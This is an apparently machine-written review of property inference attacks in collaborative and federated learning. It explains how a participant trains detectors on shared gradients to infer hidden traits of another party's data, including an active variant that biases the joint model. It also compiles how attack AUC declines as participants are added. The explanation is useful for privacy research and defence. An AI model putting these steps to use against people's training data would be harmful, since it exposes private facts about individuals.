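# Property inference in collaborative and federated learning: how attack accuracy changes with the number of participants

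## What is property inference, and what do participants reveal when they train together?

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. In the best-known form, federated learning, a central server coordinates the parties, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. The parties share only changes to the model. In a property inference attack, one party uses these changes to work out a characteristic of another party's data, often one unrelated to the model's purpose.

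In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues had two participants train a model to tell men from women in photographs of faces. One participant's photos changed during training. They included one person's face in the first 500 rounds and again between rounds 1,500 and 2,000, and a second person's face between rounds 500 and 1,000 and again from round 2,000 to the end at 2,500. The other participant never saw these photos, but it had other pictures of both people and of a third person who was absent from the first participant's data. It used these pictures to train a detector for each face, a separate small model that takes the exchanged updates as input. The detectors for the first two people gave their highest scores in the rounds where those people appeared, while the third person's score stayed very low throughout.

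The joint model is trained only to classify people as men or women, not to tell individuals apart. Melis and colleagues point out that the timing of a face's appearance could itself be revealing, for example if a stranger starts to appear in someone's data right after that person uploads photos from a trip. They call the party that spies the adversary and the party it spies on the target. K is the number of participants, including the adversary.

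### Gradients, batches and updates

A model like the gender classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (θ stands for the whole list). Training is a search for values of θ that make the model's mistakes small. A loss function L measures those mistakes, giving a higher loss the further the model's answer is from the correct label.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would grow if that parameter went up a little and the rest stayed put. To shrink the loss, the training program moves every parameter a small step the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Going through the entire dataset for each step would take too long, so in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the program takes a handful of examples, a batch b, and computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch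 alone:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(b;\theta)$$

Then it takes the next batch. In the face experiments a batch was normally 32 photos and η was 0.01.

An update is whatever a participant sends in one round. It may be a gradient, or the total change in the participant's copy of the model after many gradient steps. Either way, it depends on the photos used to compute it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) gave federated learning its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They noted that an update cannot contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. But they also noted, in a footnote, that when a model's inputs are simple lists of words, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user has typed. They added that individual training examples are harder to recover from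 the sum of many gradients from a dense image model, though attacks remain possible, and they did not measure how much harder.

### Two ways of training together

In synchronised SGD all participants take each step together. At the start of round t everyone downloads the current model $\theta_{t-1}$ from the server. Participant k picks one batch $b_k$ of its own data, computes the gradient $g_t^k = \nabla L(b_k;\theta_{t-1})$ and sends it in. The server waits until every gradient has arrived, adds them up and takes one step:

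$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_t^k$$

Everyone then downloads the new model and picks another batch.

Melis and colleagues attacked this version. Federated-learning papers usually call the scheme FedSGD, though its definition can vary slightly. In McMahan and colleagues' original, each participant computes the gradient over all of its local data, and the server averages the gradients, weighted by dataset size. *No More Guessing* (2026), a paper on recovering training records from updates, also assumes full-batch gradients. The difference matters to an attacker because a gradient over the whole dataset combines batches that the one-batch version would expose one at a time.

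Sending a gradient for every single step takes a lot of communication. Model averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised SGD in their experiments. A participant downloads $\theta_{t-1}$ as before, but then runs many SGD steps by itself, working through its entire dataset, perhaps several times over. It ends up with its own version of the model, $\theta_t^k$, and sends that to the server, which averages the versions:

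$$\theta_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_t^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant k holds and n is the total, so a hospital with twice as many records counts twice as much. The participant's update in this scheme is the change it made, $\theta_t^k - \theta_{t-1}$. In large deployments, the server calls on only a random fraction of the participants in each round, called the cohort, and the sum runs over those alone. Melis and colleagues had everyone take part in every round.

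### What one participant can compute

In neither scheme does a participant receive anyone else's update. It does receive the joint model again and again, and nothing stops it from keeping copies. The difference between one version and the next is the round's aggregate, meaning the sum or weighted average of all the updates. The adversary knows one term of that aggregate, its own, and can take it out. For synchronised SGD:

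$$\sum_{k \neq \mathrm{adv}} g_t^k = \frac{\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t}{\eta} - g_t^{\mathrm{adv}}$$

If a parameter falls from 0.50 to 0.10 in one round with a learning rate of 0.1, the participants' gradients for it add up to 4. If the adversary sent 1, the others sent a total of 3. With two participants, that 3 is the target's gradient. With three, the other two could have sent 3 and 0, or 5 and −2, and the adversary can't tell which from this parameter alone.

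The same subtraction works for model averaging:

$$\sum_{k \neq \mathrm{adv}} \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\theta_t^k-\theta_{t-1}\right) = \left(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\right) - \frac{n_{\mathrm{adv}}}{n}\left(\theta_t^{\mathrm{adv}}-\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

Here the adversary also needs to know its own share of the total data, which is 1/K if all K participants hold the same amount. The remainder after the subtraction is also more thoroughly mixed, because each participant combines all its batches into one update before the server combines their updates.

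All this assumes that the adversary has both versions of the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a malicious participant can inspect what the server sends in the rounds that participant joins. If the server selects the participant only occasionally, the participant misses some versions, and the difference between two versions received far apart combines the changes from several rounds.

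The server is better placed than a participant to infer properties, because it receives each update separately. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to stop the server from seeing individual updates. In the basic form of the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. If updates reveal which words people typed, the server can then tell that at least one participant typed a given word, but not who. Secure aggregation does not hinder the adversary of Melis and colleagues, a fellow participant that already worked from the aggregate. *BlindFL* (2025), a design in which the server handles only encrypted updates,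 still treats malicious participants as an open threat.

### Other things an adversary might want to know

An adversary can use the same material in several attacks to learn different things. In membership inference, the adversary already has an exact record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. This alone can cause harm. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Melis and colleagues also tested membership inference on a gender classifier that two parties trained on location check-ins. They inferred whether a given person's list of places was in the other party's data, and 99% of their positive predictions were correct.

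In a reconstruction attack, an adversary who does not have a training record, such as a photo, tries to compute it from the update. The survey *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that recover images pixel by pixel and texts word by word from exchanged gradients. Some reconstruction attacks need a more powerful adversary than a curious participant. The attack in *No More Guessing* requires a malicious server that alters the model parameters before sending them out.

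People also confuse reconstruction with learning what a whole class looks like. Model inversion, for example, uses access to the finished model to produce a typical member of a class. The resulting images resemble the training images, but according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the method cannot directly reconstruct the training data. When Melis and colleagues applied a related technique to a gender classifier, they got generic female faces, and nobody could tell from these whether a specific woman's photo had been in the training set. The confusion arises with face recognition, where each class is a single person, so a typical member of the class resembles the training photos whether or not the attack has recovered any of them.

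Property inference tests whether some part of the training data has a characteristic that the class as a whole does not share, rather than recovering a record or a typical face. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) gives the example of a gender classifier trained on Bob's photos, from which an adversary infers that Alice is in some of them. Record-level differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any single record can change what an observer sees. This bounds membership inference by definition, but it does not prevent an inference about a whole group of records.

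Melis and colleagues call the leakage in their paper's title "unintended" to distinguish it from what any useful model must reveal about its training data. They argue that to show a breach of privacy, one must at least show that the adversary learned more about the training inputs than about other members of the same classes. If a face recogniser has a class for Bob and reveals that Bob wears glasses, that is a feature of the class, and it is unclear that a good recogniser could or should hide it. But if Bob's photos are used to train a gender classifier, and an adversary learns that the people in them wear glasses, the model has leaked a fact irrelevant to its task. Melis and colleagues call such a leak "purely an artifact of the learning process".

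Melis and colleagues also say that glasses have no correlation with gender, which is a slight overstatement. In their face dataset, the correlation was −0.025 for sunglasses and 0.157 for ordinary eyeglasses. A correlation of 0.157 means that gender accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in who wears eyeglasses, so their argument still holds, but "nearly unrelated" would be more exact. Guo and colleagues use "property inference" to include inferring properties that characterise entire classes, which is close to the reverse of what Melis and colleagues mean by it.

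### Whose property is it?

Researchers use the term "property inference" whether the property belongs to a single batch, one participant's dataset or the training data as a whole.

The presence of a face that comes and goes during training is a property of individual batches. The same paper gives another example, in which the joint model detects young adults in group photos and the adversary infers, round by round, whether the people in the photos are of the same gender. Melis and colleagues see this as a step towards working out social relationships. Synchronised SGD exposes batches directly, but model averaging does not, because each update covers the participant's entire dataset.

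An attacker targeting one participant's training data might try to infer who wrote the reviews in it. *FedMeNF* (2025) gives another example, in which the server tries to find out whether each participant owns a sedan, an SUV or a coupe.

Most work on property inference outside collaborative learning concerns the training set as a whole. NIST defines property inference as learning global information about the training data, such as the fraction of examples with a sensitive attribute. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of an adversary who estimates the ratio of men to women in the training data of a model that classifies race. Formally, the adversary must decide whether a model was trained on data in which a fraction $t_0$ has the property or on data in which a larger fraction $t_1$ does. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations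 in Multitask Learning* (2025) observes that setting $t_0 = 0$ turns this into a test of whether the property occurs at all.

How worrying a leak is depends on the level. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that properties of a whole training set may embarrass the model's owner but can hardly disclose anything about a particular person. He makes an exception for federated learning where a participant's data concern one person or a few, such as a phone that trains on its owner's health measurements. This exception looks too narrow, because in the gender-classifier case the target's photos may show dozens of people, and the adversary still learns that one particular person is among them. That leak is personal because the property itself is about one person, however many people the dataset covers.

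### How researchers score the attack

A detector gives each update a score, and a higher score means the property is more likely to be present. The usual way to grade these scores is the area under the curve (AUC). Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

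Say a detector scores six batches. The three that contain the face get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each batch that contains the face with each one that doesn't gives nine pairs. The batch with the face scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

In papers on this attack, "accuracy" or "performance" mostly refers to an AUC. Melis and colleagues, however, report precision for membership inference, the share of positive calls that are right, because that attack gives a yes or no and has no scores to rank. *FedMeNF* reports classification accuracy, the share of cars assigned to the right category. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) warn in *SoK* that such figures need a baseline. If 80% of the participants drove sedans, an adversary who always said "sedan" would be 80% accurate without looking at any updates.

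AUC can mislead too, because it does not account for how rare the property is. This matters little in the two-party batch experiments, where half of the target's batches contained the property. But an adversary might watch 1,000 batches of which only 10 contain a certain face. If its detector catches 8 of those 10 and raises a false alarm on one in ten of the rest, it produces 99 false alarms and 8 correct ones, even though its AUC could well be above 0.9.

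## How does a participant read a property out of the updates?

The adversary in the attack by Melis and colleagues is an ordinary participant. If there is only one other participant, the adversary can subtract its own update from the round's aggregate to get the target's gradient. It doesn't need to know who the other participants are, and according to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), it needs only what a participant can see, with no help from the server. The adversary receives a new aggregate in every round, and *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that an attacker inside the training process is stronger than an outsider who can only query a model.

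The numbers in a gradient aren't labeled with properties such as "sunglasses", so the adversary needs auxiliary data to interpret them, meaning its own examples with and without the property. A detector can learn from these examples how gradients differ between the two cases. For this to work, the property must affect the gradient, even if it is unrelated to the model's task.

### What a gradient records

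A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. The numbers that go into a layer are its features. In an image model, the features near the photo describe small patches of light and dark, and those further up describe larger patterns. In the simplest case, a layer with parameters $W_l$ turns its features $h_l$ into

$$h_{l+1} = W_l\,h_l$$

To find the gradient, the training program starts from the loss at the end of the network and works backwards. At each layer it computes the error from the layer above, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs changed a little. The gradient for the layer's parameters is this error multiplied by the layer's features:

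$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l+1}}\,h_l^{\top}$$

Say a layer has the features 2, 0 and 1, and the errors for its two outputs are 0.5 and −1. The gradient then has two rows, (1, 0, 0.5) and (−2, 0, −1), each equal to the features multiplied by one of the errors. Someone who has only the gradient can tell that the second feature was zero and that the first was twice the third. These features come from the photo, and the correct label, man or woman, affects the gradient only through the errors. If a layer responds to dark patches around the eyes, sunglasses will affect its gradient whatever the task is.

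For a batch of 32 photos, the program averages 32 such products, so nobody can simply read off the features of one photo. But if all 32 people wear sunglasses, the average will tend to differ from the average for a batch where nobody does. Image models mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of parameters across the picture. The arithmetic for these layers is a little different, but the gradient still combines errors with features.

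### Words leave a plainer trace

Models that read text leak more directly. Their first layer, the embedding layer, is a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary (100 numbers per row in the models that Melis and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews). A batch of reviews uses only the rows for the words that occur in it. The other rows don't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero, and the rows with non-zero gradients reveal which words are in the batch. McMahan and colleagues had already noticed this in models that take simple lists of words. Models of people's check-ins leak locations in the same way because they treat each place as a word.

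The membership inference attack requires only this list. The adversary checks whether all the words of a given review, or all the places on a person's list, appear together in one of the target's batches. The attack never misses a true member, because every word of a review in the batch is on the batch's list. But it produces more false positives as batches grow, because a longer list is more likely to contain all the words of some unrelated review. On Yelp reviews of health services, 92% of the positive calls were correct with batches of 32, and 62% with batches of 512. On location check-ins, precision fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000.

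### Training a detector

To infer a property, the adversary does its normal part in the training in each round and then computes two more gradients, which it keeps private. One is computed on a batch of its own examples that have the property, and the other on a batch of examples that don't. After collecting these labeled gradients over many rounds, it trains a detector on them and applies the detector to the gradients it observed from the target. Melis and colleagues call this attack passive because the adversary changes nothing about the joint training.

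The adversary computes its examples on the same versions of the joint model that the target receives, because a gradient depends on the model's current parameters as well as on the data. The same 32 photos would give quite different gradients in round 10 and round 2,000.

When the adversary works from word lists, the detector is a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. For everything else, Melis and colleagues tried several kinds of detector and got the best results from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 50. Because a full gradient is so long, they first divided it into blocks and kept only the largest entry in each. Training a detector took less than a minute on average and did not require a graphics processor, so computing power is not much of an obstacle to this attack.

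The detector gives each round's update a score between 0 and 1. If the property belongs to a single batch, such as a face that appears in only some batches, the adversary uses that round's score directly. If it belongs to the target's whole dataset, the adversary averages the scores over all rounds. Suppose the scores scatter widely around 0.6 when the property is present and around 0.4 when it is absent. A single score is then weak evidence, but the average of several hundred can separate the two cases well. Averaging doesn't correct an error that recurs in every round, as would happen if the target's camera darkened every photo and the detector misclassified the darkening as sunglasses.

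### Results with two participants

The broadest test used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 small photos of 5,749 people. Melis and colleagues divided the photos evenly between the adversary and the target, so that each had the same share of photos with the property. Half of the target's batches contained only photos with the property, and the other half contained none. They tested 16 combinations of a main task and a property, and the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0 in every one.

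| Property to infer | Main tasks of the joint model | Correlation between task and property | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person labelled Black | Gender, smile, age, eyewear | −0.084 to 0.062 | 1.0 for all four |
| Person labelled Asian | Gender, smile, age, eyewear | −0.119 to 0.047 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| Sunglasses | Gender, smile, race, hair | −0.025 to 0.026 | 1.0 for all four |
| Eyeglasses | Gender, smile, race, hair | −0.116 to 0.157 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

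The detector's accuracy seems to depend more on how visible the property is in a photo of 62 by 47 pixels than on its weak remaining correlation with the task. Sunglasses had almost no correlation with any of the four tasks, but the detector found them perfectly. Ordinary eyeglasses were slightly harder to detect even though they had the highest correlation in the table, probably because thin frames cover far less of the face than sunglasses do.

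These conditions favour the adversary, and few people's photos would fall into batches where either everyone or nobody wears sunglasses. Melis and colleagues therefore also tested mixed batches, in which between 10% and 90% of the examples had the property. For photos they used FaceScrub, the face dataset from their timing experiment, and tried to detect the five people with the most pictures in it while the joint model learned to classify gender. For three of the five people, the AUC was above 0.8 when the person's face made up half of the batch, or 16 photos out of 32, and it approached 1 at higher shares.

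The attack stayed more accurate on text. The joint model learned to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, and the adversary tried to tell which of ten prolific reviewers had written some of the reviews in a batch. The AUC was above 0.95 for all ten reviewers, even when other people had written 70% of the batch.

In another experiment on Yelp, the joint model again predicted ratings, this time from 17,938 reviews of health services, and the adversary inferred which kind of doctor the reviews were about with an almost perfect AUC. This is less surprising than the results on faces, because updates to the embedding layer reveal which words the reviews contain, and those words often indicate the doctor's specialty. The detector for cardiologists put the most weight on "cardiologist", "monitor", "bed", "heart" and "ER". Some detectors also relied on company names. The top words for radiologists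 included "SimonMed", an imaging chain, and those for urologists included "Edgepark", a medical supplier. These names would be of little use in a country where neither company operates, so the near-perfect score may somewhat overstate how well the attack works in general.

The adversary can also track a property over time, as in the experiment with faces that appeared and later disappeared. In the group-photo experiment, Melis and colleagues used 18,000 pictures, each showing up to three people, from public Flickr albums. Batches in which the people in each picture were of the same gender appeared only between rounds 500 and 1,500 of 2,500. The detector's scores clearly rose when these batches appeared and fell when they stopped.

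Good training does not seem to prevent this leak. A model that overfits, meaning it fits its training examples much better than new ones, is known to leak more about who is in its training data. To test whether overfitting was the cause, Melis and colleagues trained a joint model to classify 1,412 student reviews as positive or negative. The model did well on reviews it had not seen, and kept improving, but after two passes through the data the adversary could infer the gender of the students who wrote them with an AUC of 0.98. With the reviews split evenly between the two participants and batches of 12, two passes come to fewer than 120 updates. Another experiment on the same corpus gave an AUC of 0.93 for gender, so the exact figure depends on the set-up.

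### Steering the model towards the property

A passive adversary has to hope that the joint model's features happen to separate examples with the property from examples without it. An active adversary helps this along. It adds a second output to its own copy of the model and trains the copy to do two jobs at once, the main task and recognising the property. Melis and colleagues define the joint loss as a weighted sum of the losses on the two jobs:

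$$L_{\mathrm{joint}} = \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{main}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{property}}$$

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the main task and the property. The adversary sends the gradient of this loss as its update. It keeps the second output on its own machine, but both outputs use the joint model's layers. The target then downloads a model that better separates data with the property from data without it, and computes its next gradients with that model. This makes it easier to tell whether those gradients came from data with the property.

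The formula does not match the accompanying experiment. In the formula, setting α to 1 leaves only the main task, which would be the passive attack, and setting it to 0 leaves only the property, so raising α should weaken the attack. But in the experiment α = 0 is the passive attack, and the AUC rises with α. Most likely the formula has the two weights reversed, and α in the experiment is the weight on the property. The mismatch is in both the preprint and the version that Melis and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. The experiment's α = 0.7 would put 30% of the weight on the property according to the printed formula, but 70% if α is the weight on the property.

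In this experiment, the joint model classified gender on FaceScrub, and the adversary looked for one person, whose face made up half of the photos in a single batch. This was one of the two people who had been harder to detect with the passive attack. At α = 0.7, the person's photos formed a tighter group in the model's last layer than they did under the passive attack. Melis and colleagues conclude that an active adversary can do this without much damage to the main task, but they don't report how well the joint model still classified gender in this experiment. Because the experiment covered only one person, it shows that the mechanism works but not how much an active adversary gains in general.

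Whether such an adversary breaks the rules depends on the definition. Melis and colleagues call it "honest-but-curious", a cryptographer's term for a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from it. They reason that the protocol governs the messages but not the values a party puts into them, and the adversary's messages are all well formed. De Cristofaro, one of Melis's co-authors, later gave the same attack as an example of an active attack, and wrote that the division between passive and active roughly mirrors the one between honest-but-curious and fully malicious. The second description seems more apt from the other participants' point of view, since the adversary deliberately changes the model they all receive. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* describes an attack by Xu and Li that also has an active version. It uses CycleGAN, a network built to turn one kind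 of image into another, to reconstruct gradients that have the target attribute.

### Why a gender classifier would notice sunglasses

The gradient formula shows how a feature gets into an update, but not why a model trained only to tell men from women would have features that respond to sunglasses or race.

Melis and colleagues examined a gender classifier with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map so that similar lists end up close together. In the three lower layers they examined, the photos clustered by whether the person was labelled Black. They clustered by gender only in a higher layer. This makes sense because the network has to pick out edges, colours and textures and combine them into larger shapes before it can classify gender. A detector for sunglasses or skin colour would start from much the same features.

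Song and Shmatikov (2019), two of the four researchers, followed this up in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They compared gender classifiers at different stages of training with models trained to predict a sensitive attribute, which was race in one dataset and identity in the other. The lower layers of both kinds of model learned very similar features very early in training. This fits well with the attack on the student reviews succeeding after two passes, although that attack was on a text model and the comparison covered only faces.

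The higher layers also contain such information. Song and Shmatikov took the features from the last layer before the gender classifier's output and trained a second classifier to predict race from them. It was right 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common answer. On FaceScrub, a classifier trained the same way to identify people picked the right person out of 500 34% of the time, against 1.4% for guessing. Neither race nor identity was strongly associated with gender statistically in these datasets. So a higher layer can still hold other information even when photos group by gender on a map of it.

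A model can develop features that reveal a property even if the property never varied in its training data. Song and Shmatikov tested this by training gender classifiers on faces of one race only. They then fed each classifier photos of people of four races and predicted race from its features. The accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, hardly lower than when the training photos varied in race.

They also conjecture that this happens because a class like "women" contains photos of many different people, and the more varied a class is, the more complex and general the features the network has to learn. To support this, they trained one gender classifier on 50 people and another on 500, with the same total number of photos. The second classifier's layers moved further from their random starting values. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a layer can move a long way without becoming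 more general.

This leak may be hard to remove. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves that when the input doesn't fully determine the task label, any features useful for the task must also leak information about attributes other than the task. The proof covers shared features rather than gradients, but gradients are products of features and errors, so there is little reason to expect them not to leak. However, the proof doesn't establish that a particular property, such as who wears glasses, must leak.

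The gradient may carry some trace of the property even before the model has learned anything. A layer with random parameters also turns different photos into different features, and in the first layer the features are simply the pixels. Training adds features that separate photos with the property from those without it more cleanly, and the active attack exploits this.

### What the adversary needs beforehand

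The largest practical difficulty is getting auxiliary data. This is easy for general properties. An adversary who wants to know the number and gender of the people in the target's photos can use any large set of labelled pictures, and one interested in medical specialties can use any texts that contain the typical words. Targeted attacks are harder. To find out whether a certain person appears in someone's photos, the adversary must already have other photos of that person, and to recognise an author, it needs a good amount of text known to be theirs. An active adversary also needs main-task labels for the same examples.

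A stranger would often fail here, but a friend, an employer or a former partner might not. Later attacks also require auxiliary data. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on a system where participants add noise to their updates and a shuffling step removes the link between update and sender. The attacker tries to infer rough properties of the data behind each update, using a model trained on auxiliary data from a similar domain, such as public datasets or older updates.

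In the two-party experiments, the adversary had better auxiliary data than most real adversaries would. Melis and colleagues split each dataset in half, so the adversary's examples came from the same collection as the target's. The ten Yelp reviewers had written 16,207 reviews, which gave the adversary about 800 per author on average. The paper states that auxiliary data must come from the same class as the target's data but can otherwise be unrelated. These experiments don't test whether this is true, and an adversary with twenty reviews from a different website should expect a lower AUC.

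Some properties may also be undetectable with any amount of auxiliary data. Inference fails if the joint model doesn't separate the features that go with a property, and Melis and colleagues could not predict which properties this would affect. In a later experiment with more than two participants, they trained detectors for four faces in the same way, but the detectors found two of the faces and missed the other two. A low score can therefore mean either that a person is absent from the target's photos or that the model has no features that distinguish that person. The adversary can try to find out which by testing the detector on held-back examples, but this test is reliable only if the adversary's examples resemble the target's.

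## What happened to the attack when participants were added?

With more than two participants, the adversary can no longer isolate the target's gradient and can recover only the sum of the other participants' gradients. Melis and colleagues measured how much this reduces the attack's accuracy by training with between 4 and 30 participants. They chose this range to match uses that other researchers had proposed for collaborative learning, such as hospitals and biomedical institutes training on private medical records. They ran only the passive attack in these experiments.

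### Synchronised SGD with up to 30 participants

Melis and colleagues kept the training settings of the two-party tests and split the training data evenly among all participants, but gave examples with the property only to the target and the adversary. The adversary again had to identify the rounds in which the target's batch had the property, now using the aggregate of all the honest participants' gradients.

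Melis and colleagues tried two pairs of task and property on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the face photos from the two-party tests. In one, the joint model classified gender and the adversary looked for people labelled Black. In the other, the model recognised smiles and the adversary looked for sunglasses. For both properties, the attack's AUC was 1.0 with two participants and around 0.8 with 12, and it fell further as more joined. The results are plotted, and the paper's text gives only the approximate figure for 12 participants.

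They also write that the AUC degrades once the number of participants exceeds "a dozen or so". The attack already weakens before that point, since a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 removes two-fifths of the detector's advantage over guessing.

The attack weakened less on the Yelp reviews by ten prolific authors, and for some of them the AUC hardly fell even with many participants. In their introduction, Melis and colleagues make the stronger claim that the AUC stays high for many authors with 30 participants, but they don't give a number in either place. They think these authors probably use unusual combinations of words, which remain recognisable when the adversary sees the words of all participants together. So even within one dataset, there is no single number of participants at which the attack stops working.

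### Model averaging with three and five participants

Melis and colleagues tested model averaging on a much smaller scale, with three and five participants including the adversary. The joint model classified gender on FaceScrub, and the adversary tried to infer whether a particular person appeared in anyone's photos. In eight trials, that person appeared in 80% of the target participant's photos. In eight control trials, no honest participant had photos of that person. Each honest participant divided its data into ten batches for local training, so each update combined several gradient steps.

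The adversary had as many photos of the person as the target did. To train its detector, it had to simulate the whole process on its own machine. It used samples from its own data to stand in for the other participants and computed the aggregates they would produce. The detector learned to distinguish aggregates in which one update came from data with the person's face from aggregates in which none did.

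With both three and five participants, the detector gave much higher scores for two people when they were present. For two others, it failed. Melis and colleagues report the spread of the detector's scores rather than an AUC, so these results can't extend the curve for LFW. Three and five participants are also too close to show much of a trend.

The two people the detectors missed were the same two who had been harder to detect with only two participants, so the failure may have more to do with their faces than with model averaging.

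The target's dataset was probably small. Melis and colleagues used FaceScrub's 100 most photographed people, who have 18,809 photos in total, or 188 each on average. If two honest participants had split all of these photos, the target would have needed about 7,500 photos of one person. If the target and the adversary had instead each held half of an average person's photos, the target's whole dataset would have been about 120 photos. A participant with thousands of varied photos would be harder to attack than one with a few photos that mostly show the same face.

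In another experiment, the adversary and one honest participant trained for 250 rounds, and then the target joined with photos of one of the two detectable people. Melis and colleagues report values that were around 0 before the target joined and rose almost to 1 right afterwards. These are probably the detector's scores for each round, although the paper calls them AUC scores. An AUC near 0 would mean that the detector ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and an AUC can't be computed over rounds that all lack the face.

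The jump shows that a newcomer's data can become detectable as soon as the newcomer joins. But the detector might merely have reacted to an extra participant, since the aggregate changes whenever anyone joins and Melis and colleagues don't report a run in which the newcomer had no photos of the person. The eight control trials make this less likely, because they included the same number of participants as the trials with the face.

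### A second curve for the same photos

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, re-implemented the attack to test defences against it. They also ran it without any defence, and those results are the most complete published set of numbers. The joint model classified gender on LFW, and the adversary inferred race. Naseri and colleagues split the data equally and trained for 300 rounds. Again, only the target and the adversary had data with the property.

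| Participants | AUC of the attack | Accuracy of the gender classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 89% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 87% |
| 25 | 0.54 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 81% |

These results reproduce the decline. A straight line between the values for 10 and 15 participants gives an AUC of about 0.83 at 12, close to the 0.8 that Melis and colleagues found. By 25 participants the attack is hardly better than guessing, and the AUC of 0.48 at 30 is most likely due to chance.

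Naseri and colleagues write that they use the same settings as the earlier experiment, but each of their participants trained for ten passes through its own data before sending anything. This is model averaging, whereas Melis and colleagues used synchronised SGD for their LFW curve. The agreement at 12 participants is a little surprising, because model averaging should give the adversary less information. Naseri and colleagues don't state what share of the target's photos had the property, and a high share could make up for some of the difference. The two studies also share a dataset and an author, De Cristofaro, so the second is not a fully independent check.

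### Other measurements

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test from the server's side. Because of secure aggregation, the server saw only the sum of the updates, much as a fellow participant would. The joint model again classified gender on LFW. Each participant had 32 photos and made four passes through them in batches of eight, and half of the target's photos showed people of a certain race. The server had to tell whether the target's update was part of the aggregate. Lam and colleagues plot the AUC and describe it as degrading quickly as the number of participants rises. Their main result is a way for the server to separate the updates again, after which having more participants gives little protection.

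| Study and data | Training scheme | Participants | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, LFW | Synchronised SGD | 2 | 1.0 |
| Melis and colleagues, LFW | Synchronised SGD | 12 | About 0.8, then falling up to 30 |
| Melis and colleagues, Yelp authors | Synchronised SGD | 4 to 30 | Little decline for some authors |
| Melis and colleagues, FaceScrub | Model averaging | 3 and 5 | Not reported; two faces found, two missed |
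| Naseri and colleagues, LFW | Model averaging | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 0.97, 0.87, 0.76, 0.70, 0.54, 0.48 |
| Lam and colleagues, LFW | Model averaging | Various | Falls quickly; plotted only |

More recent work adds little to this. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) replicated the single-batch attack and gave the adversary the gradients of single records, without mixing in gradients from other participants. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PIAFGNN*, attacked federated models trained on graphs, meaning data about items and the links between them. They inferred properties with more than 70% accuracy in most cases, but this figure does not show how accuracy depends on the number of participants. All the measurements in the table that show a decline as participants are added therefore come from one collection of faces.

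Reconstruction attacks seem to lose accuracy with far fewer participants than property inference does. Lam and colleagues also tried to recover images from aggregated gradients, with each participant contributing the gradient of one image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher the closer the recovered image is to the original, was 36.5 decibels for one participant, 18.8 for two, 13.9 for four and 6.1 for 32. Going from one participant to two made the average squared error about 59 times as large. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, likewise concludes that such attacks by fellow participants degrade significantly as participants are added. Property inference probably still works with more participants because the adversary only needs to detect a characteristic, not recover every pixel.

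### What else changed along with the number of participants

In the experiments by Melis and by Naseri, the total amount of data was fixed, so each participant had less data as more joined. An even split of LFW gives each participant about 6,600 photos when there are two participants, 1,100 when there are 12, and 440 when there are 30. Under synchronised SGD, the target still computes its gradient on 32 photos. But the adversary's share shrinks, and an adversary with no other source of auxiliary data must train its detector on far fewer examples. Some of the decline could then come from a worse detector rather than from the other participants' gradients.

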